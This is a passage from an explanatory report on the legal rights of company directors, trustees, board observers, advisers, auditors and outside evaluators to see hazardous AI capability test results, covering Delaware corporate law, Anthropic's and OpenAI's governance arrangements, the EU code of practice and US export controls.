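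If the board sends a delegate, someone outside the company still sees the hazardous detail, but the number of readers stays very small. This works only if the delegate knows the subject. For example, part of Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6 was that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR did not investigate this closely because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The board should also choose the delegate itself rather than rely on someone the company picked.

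Outsiders could instead repeat the test themselves, without seeing the developer's transcripts. This is a good way to expose weak prompting, because if they get a much higher score by sound methods, the developer's figure was too low. A second low score proves less, because the outsiders may have had too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Repeating a test also produces new dangerous transcripts, which the evaluators then have to protect.

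### Senator Rockefeller's letter

An overseer can see a secret and still be unable to judge it. In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international calls and emails without court orders. His administration told only a few members of Congress, who from January 2003 included Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee.

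After a second briefing in July 2003, Rockefeller sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel on his own. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. Cheney never replied, according to *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014), a memo by people who had worked for the senator.

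Rockefeller published the letter in December 2005, after the press had revealed the programme. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, accused him of "feigning helplessness". Roberts said in a statement that Rockefeller could have spoken to other briefed members, objected at the briefings or proposed legislation (reprinted in The American Spectator, *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*). Cheney later said nobody in the room had objected (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*).

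Rockefeller may also have been freer to consult others than he believed. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) finds that arguably no statute stopped briefed leaders from telling other committee members. But it quotes Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, who said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to such briefings. Roberts's options would have let Rockefeller protest, but none would have given him a technical or legal opinion.

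People with the right expertise did find a problem. In autumn 2003 a new Justice Department lawyer, Jack Goldsmith, began to re-examine the programme's legal basis, and in March 2004 the acting attorney general refused to certify part of it. The NSA's director decided to continue, partly because the members of Congress he had just briefed were supportive, according to a leaked draft report by the agency's inspector general cited by Adler and colleagues. In 2005 the administration again pointed to its briefings as proof that Congress had vetted the programme. Some of the Democrats who had been briefed denied this, according to CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*.

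A director who hears about a dangerous finding in a closed meeting, without notes or an expert, runs the same risk of approving something they could not assess. Before accepting such a briefing, the director can ask to bring a vetted specialist and have the minutes record what the board did not see. Congress has since put a time limit on one kind of restricted briefing. Under a law for the 2010 budget year, a president who tells only eight congressional leaders about a covert action must give all members of the intelligence committees access within 180 days or give reasons for continuing the restriction.

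## What company directors may demand under Delaware law

A director of a Delaware company can get a court order to see more of the company's information, an option Rockefeller didn't have when he protested about his briefings. Anthropic and OpenAI work mainly in California, but both are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors may see.

A director's right to company information is much wider than a stockholder's because directors manage the company, or supervise the people who do, and a court can hold them liable if they neglect this. Delaware judges have long reasoned that people with that responsibility need the information to carry it out.

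Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives any director the right to examine the company's records for a purpose reasonably related to the position of director. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes without a jury. The company must then prove that the director's purpose is improper. The court can order an inspection and attach any limits or conditions it thinks right.

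The burden of proof can decide a case. John Schnatter, the founder of the pizza chain Papa John's, asked for company records while he was a director. In 2019, the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that Papa John's, which called no witnesses of its own at trial, had failed to prove that his purpose was improper. The court let him inspect the four categories of documents still in dispute, subject to certain limits.

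A director can't demand everything. In *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), the court required directors of a technology company to narrow broad requests to specific documents relevant to their purpose, according to the law firm Morris James. A demand for "all safety records" is therefore weaker than one for the scores, methods and human comparisons behind a particular release decision.

### Three cases about shutting a director out

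The leading cases concern legal advice, which companies normally have a right to keep confidential. If a company can't keep even its lawyers' advice from a director, it will struggle to justify withholding ordinary records.

In *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1996), Moore had financed a management buyout through Cordant and could name one of Cordant's directors. After Moore turned down an offer for its shares, the other directors began excluding its nominee from discussions about buying them back. The court held that Cordant could not use privilege to deny this director the legal advice the rest of the board had received. Laster (2023) explains in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* that the directors and the company are joint clients of the company's lawyers, so they have no secrets from one another on the matters they share.

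The court gave Moore the same access to information as the director Moore had nominated. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, points out that a director who also works for an investor can't avoid sharing what they know with it. A developer that tells an investor's nominee about an unpatched flaw should therefore assume that the investor may learn of it too, unless a confidentiality agreement rules this out.

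*Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013) involved a plainer attempt at concealment. Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founder of its largest stockholder. The other directors secretly planned a financial restructuring, and days before the vote the company's lawyer assured Kalisman that no transaction was under consideration. On a Friday he received eleven documents totaling 385 pages for a board meeting the next day.

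Laster called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature" and held that a company can't choose which directors receive which information. There are three limits on a director's right to privileged material:

- Prior agreement: the director may have accepted restrictions in advance.
- An openly formed committee: the board may set up a committee without the director, who must know about it, and the committee may keep its own lawyers' advice confidential as far as its work requires.
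- Known adversity: once the director and the company are openly opposed on some matter, the director can no longer expect to share the company's legal advice about it.

These limits helped Morgans only from the Saturday of the vote, when the others formed a subcommittee without Kalisman and the conflict became open. The company had to hand over the earlier advice.

Bouchard (2020), in *In re WeWork Litigation*, decided whether executives alone can impose such limits. A committee of two WeWork directors had sued the investor SoftBank for backing out of an offer to buy up to $3 billion of the company's shares. The board appointed two temporary directors to decide whether the committee had authority to sue, and they concluded that it did not. The committee asked for management's communications with the company's lawyers to find out whether management had influenced this process, but management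 refused.

Bouchard, then head of the Court of Chancery, ruled that executives can't withhold the company's privileged information from a director on their own authority, because the board oversees them. The order covered discussions among managers and lawyers, so a director's right to information extends well beyond the papers executives prepare for board meetings.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

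In March 2025 the Delaware General Assembly (2025) passed SB 21, which narrowed what stockholders may inspect. Section 220 had not previously defined "books and records". According to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records?* (2025), courts had sometimes let stockholders see directors' and officers' emails and text messages, and other stockholders then tried to use those rulings to get far more. The new law defines "books and records" as nine kinds of mostly formal documents, including board minutes, annual accounts and materials given to the board in connection with its actions.

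| | Stockholder | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder | Reasonably related to the position of director |
| Records | Stock ledger, list of stockholders and the nine kinds of document | The same, plus "other corporate records" |
| Burden of proof | On the stockholder, who must show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing if that is the reason for asking | On the company, which must prove an improper purpose |
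| Going beyond the nine kinds | Normally needs a compelling need and clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary | No extra test |
| Redaction | The company may remove what is not specifically related to the purpose | No such power in the statute, but the court may set conditions |

The amendment added the words "and other corporate records" to section 220(d) only to preserve directors' existing inspection rights. Without those words, the new definition of "books and records" might have limited directors to the documents listed for stockholders. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) confirm that the list does not limit what a director may inspect.

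Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* describes a case in which a court has already applied the higher standard for stockholders. The stockholders complained of gaps in a company's board minutes and asked for informal materials to fill them. Older precedent might have supported their request, but the court found that they had not met the new standard. A director seeking the same materials would not have had to meet it.

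Stockholders can still obtain some safety information. If a board reads a test report before it votes to release a model, the report is among the "materials provided to the board". A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing needs only a credible basis for suspecting it, which Holmes, Crough and colleagues still consider a low bar in *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that in exceptional circumstances this basis can include evidence that appears after the stockholder's demand (Rosenello and Brown, 2026, *Hindsight Is 20/20?*). The company may insist on confidentiality, but the statute lets it redact only what is irrelevant to the stockholder's purpose, so it cannot use that power to remove relevant material because it is dangerous. The company therefore has a good reason to leave an elicitation method out of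 the board's papers and let the directors who need it read it separately, though a court might still treat it as material provided to the board.

Courts have had little time to settle these questions. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld two sections of SB 21 in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), but the changes to inspection rights are in a third section. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) treats those changes as fully in force and noted in July that courts had issued few significant opinions on them.

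### Refusing a director because the finding is hazardous

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on whether a company may withhold information from a director because the information itself is dangerous. The existing cases are about money and control, so applying them to information about a pathogen or a cyberweapon involves some guesswork.

Suppose an independent director has to vote on a model's release and asks for the full transcripts of its virology tests, but the head of security refuses for fear of a leak. If the head of security acted alone, the refusal would very probably fail, because the reasoning in *WeWork* applies to any executive who overrides a director. A majority of the board couldn't simply back the refusal either, since a company may not choose which of its directors receive information. The majority would need to rely on something like the limits in *Kalisman*, which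 a court would first have to extend, because they concern privileged material and test transcripts usually aren't privileged.

A prior agreement is the most promising of the three. The law firm Katten, writing in the National Law Review, suggests that investors consider access agreements before directors take their seats. A developer could ask every new director to agree to read hazardous material only in a secure room and to take no copies. An agreement never to see such material is riskier for the company, because the courts have not fully decided how far directors can waive access to information they need to do their duty.

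A safety committee could also hold the transcripts on the board's behalf. If the board forms the committee openly, directors outside it might have to accept its conclusions without seeing the details. This would limit how many people read the transcripts, but it would not give management grounds to refuse the committee access. The law is also unsettled on how much a committee must report to the rest of the board.

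Adversity is a poor ground for withholding dangerous test results from a director. A director does not become the company's opponent because a transcript is dangerous or because they ask an awkward question about it. If the director were suing over the release, the company could withhold its legal advice about the lawsuit, but it could not withhold the test results as legal advice.

The company might instead argue that the director's purpose is improper. Laster cites an old ruling that a company can't refuse a director information merely because it fears he will pass it to hostile people, though concrete evidence of intended misuse might justify refusal. Delaware Litigation (2016) describes a case from that year in which the court withheld detailed records from a director of a small company because he could use them to compete with it and damage its reputation. His main purpose was legitimate,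 but he also had a personal grudge against the other two owners. This is the nearest precedent for a refusal based on harm, and the decision depended on what this particular director might do. A company would have a strong case if it had evidence that a director planned to publish a virus recipe, but a much weaker one if it had only a general worry about leaks.

There is a serious argument for going further than these cases. The old ruling assumed that if a director misuses information, the company can go to court afterwards. This makes sense for a secret business plan, because the company bears the loss and money can make up for it. It makes much less sense for a method of building a weapon, since the victims would be strangers and a court could not make the method secret again. The law also presumes that directors act in good faith, but a director acting in good faith may still fail to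 secure a laptop.

But a court can usually deal with a risk of careless handling by controlling how the director reads the material. Section 220(d) lets the court set conditions, so a judge could order inspection in a secure room, on the developer's own machine, with no phone and no copies. *Kalisman* is a modest precedent, in which the court allowed a class of documents marked for Kalisman only, which he could not share even with the investment firm he had helped to found. A judge would probably impose such conditions rather than refuse a director outright.

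The company's best argument for withholding a particular item may be that the director doesn't need it. To vote on a release, a director may need to know that the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed, but not the exact instructions that made it succeed. Under *Chammas*, the director has to explain how the request relates to the decision. The company could offer the failed attempts, the scores and a specialist's report on the rest, and the director would then have to explain what else the decision requires. That would be easier if the specialist reported that the testing was poor.

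A director's right to information under Delaware law doesn't override federal law. If a result is classified, for example, a Delaware judge can't order the company to show it to a director who lacks the necessary clearance.

### The duty to know about central risks

Directors also have a duty to stay informed. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the Court of Chancery held that a board must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings it important information. Later decisions recognised that directors can fail in this duty either by setting up no reporting system or by consciously ignoring the information they receive from one.

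*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the stockholder who sued, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it because food safety was critical to a company that makes only food, and the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no effort to monitor it. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead and did not find the directors liable.

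A frontier developer's board that approves powerful models but has no regular way of hearing about their biological and cyber capabilities looks a lot like Blue Bell's. If management said that findings about those capabilities were too dangerous to share with any director, the board could hardly accept this and still claim to be monitoring the risk.

*Caremark* requires a board to have a reasonable reporting system, but it does not entitle every director to every transcript. A board could meet the duty with regular scores, warnings when a model approaches a threshold, and a direct line to the people who run the tests. Liability also requires bad faith, which is hard to prove. The duty is clearest where a company risks breaking the law, as with food safety rules. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, the Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to foresee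 a business risk. A developer might argue that a model's ability to help with a weapon is closer to Citigroup's mortgage losses than to Blue Bell's listeria, at least where no statute requires the developer to control the danger. That argument would be hard to make about a model that could help kill people, but no court has yet had to rule on it.

Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to reports from outside experts if the director reasonably believes the subject is within the expert's competence and the company, or someone acting for it, chose the expert with reasonable care. A board whose directors do not understand virology can therefore send a specialist to read the transcripts and rely on that person's report when it votes.

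The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive and without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not rely on the talk as a report, because the chief executive was poorly informed about the terms. A ten-minute assurance that a model is "below the threshold", from an executive who has not studied the tests, might also fail to protect a board. A specialist's report is a weaker basis for a vote if the specialist could not see the successful attempts, so the board should ask about this before relying on the report.

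Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on others, but it does not change their right to inspect, so a director need not settle for an expert's summary. A director who wants to take a specialist into the reading room should ask explicitly, because section 220 provides for a stockholder's agent but does not mention one for a director.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their founding documents. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit.

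Public benefit corporation status creates no separate right to information, but it makes a proper purpose easier to show. A director who asks whether a model could help someone start an epidemic is asking about people whose interests the board has to weigh, whereas management at an ordinary company might say that a remote risk to outsiders has little to do with a director's job. The duty to weigh those interests also gives the company a reason to insist on a secure room, because a leak would harm the same people.

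Only stockholders who own at least 2 percent of the shares, or at a listed company shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue to enforce this balance. A member of the public who is worried about a model has no right to see its test results. Anthropic's trustees have only the rights that their trust and the company's founding documents give them.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which then controlled the whole organisation, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a podcast interview the next year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

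Keach Hagey reported a more specific example in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Altman had told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one.

OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI hid a dangerous finding, but it shows how much a board depends on what its chief executive chooses to tell it.

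Delaware law would have supported Toner's request for the documents. OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit without stockholders, but so was the company in *Kirby v. Kirby* (1987), the case from which Laster traces the joint-client rule. That company had members instead, and its directors still had access to its legal advice. The right to inspect was less useful for the launch of ChatGPT, because a director can't demand the records of a launch without knowing that one is planned. To learn of launches in time, a board needs a standing rule on what management must report and when. The rule could require management to report every test result that crosses a threshold at least two weeks before a vote.

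Directors who ask for information can also lose their seats. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. In the *FairXchange* case, a director formally asked for documents about the sale of the company, and stockholders removed him the next day. At Tribal Ready, a public benefit corporation, a director demanded records in June 2025. Twelve days later, holders of a majority of the shares delivered a document replacing the board (*Scott A. Dinsmore v. Tribal Ready, PBC*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2026). The director sued within a week, and a magistrate dismissed the suit in January 2026. Even a strong right to information may not help a director much if the people who control the votes want someone else on the board.

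## What trustees, observers, advisers and auditors may demand

A company director has the right under Delaware law to go to court for records by virtue of holding the office. Other outside overseers can demand only what a contract, the company's charter, a settlement with a government or a statute gives them. These documents differ in what they cover and in what the overseer can do if the developer refuses.

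### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share of a special class, Class T, and has no financial stake in the company. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists one empty seat and four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the US government on national security. All four would probably need a specialist's help to interpret the transcript of a virology test.

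Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy under the filing, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That probably overstates its power, since the Class T share carries no vote on general stockholder matters.

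The best public account of what the trustees may see is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who helped design the trust. It describes an agreement with the company under which trustees can request any information "reasonably appropriate to the accomplishment of the Trust's purpose". The trust exists to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, so a finding that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is directly relevant to that purpose. The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation.

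Anthropic may withhold information for certain purposes. Morley and colleagues give two examples: protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding an expense that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. Neither covers hazardous material, but these are only examples, so the agreement may also contain a security exception.

Even without such an exception, Anthropic could argue that a particular item isn't "reasonably appropriate" to the trustees' work. The argument would be fairly strong for an elicitation method. Trustees deciding whether to keep a director need to know how the board handled a finding, and they can usually learn this from the scores, the minutes and the dates the board received each report. The argument would be much weaker if the trust's own directors disagreed about whether the testing was sound. The trustees would then have to decide which director to believe,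 and might need a specialist to read the transcripts.

Anthropic has at times promised the trustees more than this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would tell the board and the trust of any decision to let a model go ahead, and share the underlying capability report, before proceeding. Most staff would get only a summary without the highly sensitive parts. But this promise was easier to remove than a term in the trustees' own agreement, because the board could change the policy after only consulting the trustees. The company has since rewritten the policy.

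Critics complained for years that outsiders could not check the trust's powers because its governing agreement was unpublished. On 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement was still not public, and had to presume that it let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic published the agreement with its share filing as Exhibit 99.1, one of the 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

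This answers the main complaint, but perhaps not the one about access to information. The lawyers described the information agreement as separate from the trust agreement, and Rijo does not mention it among the exhibits. Unless Anthropic has moved that agreement's terms into the trust agreement or the charter, the full list of grounds for withholding information from the trustees remains unpublished. That list would show whether the company can withhold a finding from them because it is hazardous.

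The critics also worried that others could take away the trust's powers, and the filing partly supports them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. According to Morley and colleagues, the original rules let a supermajority of stockholders amend the trust, and its key agreements with the company, without the trustees' consent. Anyone is unlikely to organise such a vote over one transcript, but a long dispute about access could end in one.

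If Anthropic refused a request, the trustees could presumably sue under their agreement. As a stockholder, the trust should also have a right to inspect minutes and papers given to the board. The trustees would have little trouble showing a proper purpose for the inspection, since the share's main function is to choose directors.

The trustees' other option is to work through the directors they elect. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, and each has a director's right to inspect, so the trustees can ask them whether they have read the transcripts and replace a director who refuses to read them.

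It is less clear whether those directors could pass on the contents. In the *Moore* case, an investor received the same information as the director it had named, but that director was understood to represent the investor. Anthropic could argue that directors elected by the trust represent the whole company, and a court might agree.

### Board observers and OpenAI's safety committee

A board observer normally gets access through an agreement between the company and an investor. The National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, publishes a model agreement that many American start-ups adapt. It entitles the observer to the papers that directors receive, in return for a promise of confidentiality. But the company may withhold papers or exclude the observer from meetings to protect legal privilege or trade secrets, or to avoid a conflict of interest.

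An elicitation method could easily count as a trade secret, because the developer keeps it confidential and competitors would value it. Under the usual terms, an observer might therefore have to leave when the board discusses a dangerous finding. Excluding observers is partly fair. In *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), a federal appeals court refused to treat two observers like directors when investors sued over a company's share offering. The observers had no vote and did not owe the stockholders a director's loyalty.

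Microsoft had a non-voting observer at OpenAI after the upheaval of November 2023 and gave up the position in July 2024. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI but also sold competing AI products, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be careful about what the observer saw.

OpenAI now has an observer whose job is safety. In October 2025 the company completed a restructuring that left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the public benefit corporation that runs its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had investigated the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Both documents are based on OpenAI's safety commitments.

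Under those commitments, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand further precautions or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though he has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the safety information its directors receive.

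Kolter is in a better position than an ordinary observer. The word "full" in his observation rights suggests that OpenAI can't send him out because a discussion involves trade secrets, although it might still try to protect legal advice. But his right as an observer depends on what the company's directors receive. If management gives them a one-page summary of a virology test, he is entitled only to that summary.

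To see the transcripts, Kolter would have to rely on the committee's power to review safety practices. OpenAI could dispute whether a review requires the full text of a hazardous exchange. But the committee can block the model's release until it is satisfied, which gives a company with a release date a strong reason to settle the dispute. In practice, the power to block a release may be more useful than any wording about access to information.

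Kolter would probably find it hard to enforce the commitments, because OpenAI made them to the attorneys general. He could report a breach to them and they could act, but they could also agree to change the terms. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the October 2025 agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. As with Anthropic's trust, the people the arrangement protects do not fully control whether it lasts.

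### Advisers and advisory councils

An unpaid adviser usually signs a non-disclosure agreement, which creates duties for the adviser and hardly any for the company. Such agreements tend to contain similar terms:

- The adviser may use confidential information only for the stated purpose, such as commenting on a safety plan.
- The adviser may not pass it on, except to people the company approves or where the law compels disclosure.
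- The duty does not cover information that is already public, or that the adviser knew before or learned independently.
- The adviser must return or destroy the material on request.
- The duty lasts a fixed number of years, often two to five, and longer for trade secrets.

Many nondisclosure agreements state that neither side has to disclose anything. So an adviser who has signed one has promised to keep a transcript secret if given it, but has no right to receive it.

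The fixed term is poorly suited to hazardous findings. A sales forecast is stale after three years, but a method for making a pathogen more dangerous may still work, and by then more people may have the equipment to use it. A developer that shows such material to an adviser should make the duty of confidentiality permanent for that material. The clause on returning documents also leaves a gap, because advisers may remember what they read after they return it.

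An advisory council can have a written right to information and still not get it. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts, and its charter lets it request information it reasonably needs. When it considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it sent the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The reasons it gave included legal privilege, privacy and safety.

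The board published the number of refusals in its decision, but that count couldn't show which questions the board had failed to ask. Later that year, after press reports about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment, the board announced that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. The company admitted that it should not have described the programme as affecting only a small number of decisions. Publicity led to this admission, but only because journalists had found out about the programme.

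Advisers without a charter can do little except resign. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had enough information to form a view and voted against even a limited trial of armed drones. Weeks later the company still announced a plan for drones with Tasers to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations worked because the members could explain them in public, which an adviser who resigns over a secret finding may be unable to do.

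### Auditors and external evaluators

A statute can give an auditor a right to information even if the client would rather withhold it. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a financial auditor may see a company's books at any time and require its staff to explain them, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor commits a crime. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give their yearly auditors all relevant data, let them into the premises and answer their questions.

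Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028. That duty implies some access to evidence, but developers and auditors may disagree about how much is enough. Legislators can narrow the disagreement by specifying what auditors are entitled to see. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have entitled auditors to the unredacted material they needed for their work. A developer could still have disputed what the auditor needed, but it could not have treated a redacted report as complete.

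An auditor who only checks that a developer ran the tests it promised does not need the transcripts. But the developer could pass such an audit with tests too weak to find anything, unless the law or the developer's own framework sets a standard for the tests.

If a client withholds evidence, a financial auditor can qualify the report or decline to give an opinion, and investors and lenders take notice. An AI auditor can likewise report that the developer refused access to transcripts. This puts pressure on the developer only if a regulator, customer or insurer cares about the result.

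The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, so no auditor can rely on it. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about access. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories agree, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. Under the code, evaluation teams should get enough access and information to test the model properly. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, past results and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also consider whether this access endangers the model's security and protect the model accordingly.

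To qualify, an external evaluator must have relevant expertise, suitable information security and, if the work involves confidential commercial information, an agreement to protect it. This is a sensible way to deal with the risk of leaks, because the company can reject an evaluator with poor security and choose another, but can't reasonably use that evaluator's shortcomings to justify having no outside evaluation.

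However, a company that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the added uncertainty. This exception may apply most often to the findings that most need an outside check, because few organisations have both the expertise in pathogens and the security to hold dangerous results.

An evaluator refused access under the code has no claim against the company. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU law behind the code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and request access to the model, including its source code. Those experts are far better placed to get access than an evaluator the developer hired.

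### The positions compared

| Overseer | Source of right | Scope | Who may refuse | Remedy if refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | Agreement with the company; charter | Information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose; notice of some board actions | Anthropic, on the agreement's grounds | Probably a contract claim; inspection as a stockholder; replacing directors |
| Chair of OpenAI's safety committee | Commitments to two attorneys general | Company board meetings and the safety information directors receive | OpenAI, mainly for material its board has not received | Report to the attorneys general; the committee can halt a release |
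| Investor's observer | Agreement with the investor | Usually the papers directors receive | The company, to protect privilege or trade secrets or avoid a conflict | Contract claim |
| Unpaid adviser | Usually none | What the company chooses to show | The company, for any reason | Resignation |
| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | SB 315 | What the audit requires | The developer may dispute what is required but must have an audit | Qualified report; action by the state |
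| External evaluator under the EU code | The developer's signature and a contract | Adequate access for the evaluation | The developer, on security grounds or under an exception | No claim of their own; the Commission can investigate |
| Auditor under H.R. 9925 | None unless it becomes law | None yet | The developer | None yet |

Overseers who depend on a contract have the most bargaining power before they accept the role, when the developer wants their name or expertise. They can ask for a clause that expressly covers hazardous findings. Without one, the developer may try to justify a refusal by citing trade secrets or unreasonable expense. The clause could require a written reason for each refusal and let an independent specialist check that reason. It could also require the developer to tell overseers that a relevant finding exists, even when it withholds the contents.

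## Export controls and overseers who are foreign nationals

US export law can bar a developer from showing a finding to an overseer who is a foreign national, even if the overseer's contract guarantees access. The law covers information as well as goods. If an American researcher explains a controlled technology to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco, the law treats the conversation as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. A company that makes a deemed export without a required licence can face heavy fines, and people who wilfully break the rules can go to prison.

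The main export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They can make it hard to show certain test results to a foreign trustee or evaluator, but much of a typical report either falls outside them or needs no licence.

### How the deemed-export rule works

A developer that wants to show something to an overseer in the United States has to answer six questions.

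1. Is it technology or source code? Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write, while object code is the version that a machine runs. BIS counts releasing source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, but not releasing object code.
2. Does an exclusion apply? Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules do not cover unclassified material that anyone can obtain without restriction, such as a paper on a public website. They also leave out the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.
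3. Does the overseer actually receive it? BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, and passing it on in speech or writing. Nobody has to hand over a copy. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways of making a deemed export.
4. Is the overseer a foreign person? According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule covers every foreign national except those with a green card (permanent residence in the United States) and protected persons such as refugees. Someone on a work visa is therefore a foreign person, however long they have lived in the country.
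5. Which country does the release count as an export to? BIS uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If a Chinese citizen later became a permanent resident of Canada, for example, the country would normally be Canada, because BIS generally goes by the status the person obtained last.
6. Does an export to that country need a licence? The Commerce Control List gives the reasons for controlling each item, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries. Most unlisted items can go to most countries without a licence.

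Much of a normal report is very unlikely to count as technology under export controls. Nobody can build anything from knowing that a model completed 14 of 20 steps in a simulated attack, or from the number of attempts, the human comparison or the developer's threshold. A transcript could count if it explains how to make something on the control list.

The exclusions have the odd result that an attack method is subject to the regulations if its developer keeps it secret, but not if the developer posts it on the internet. BIS states that research results within its jurisdiction become subject to the regulations once a company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary.

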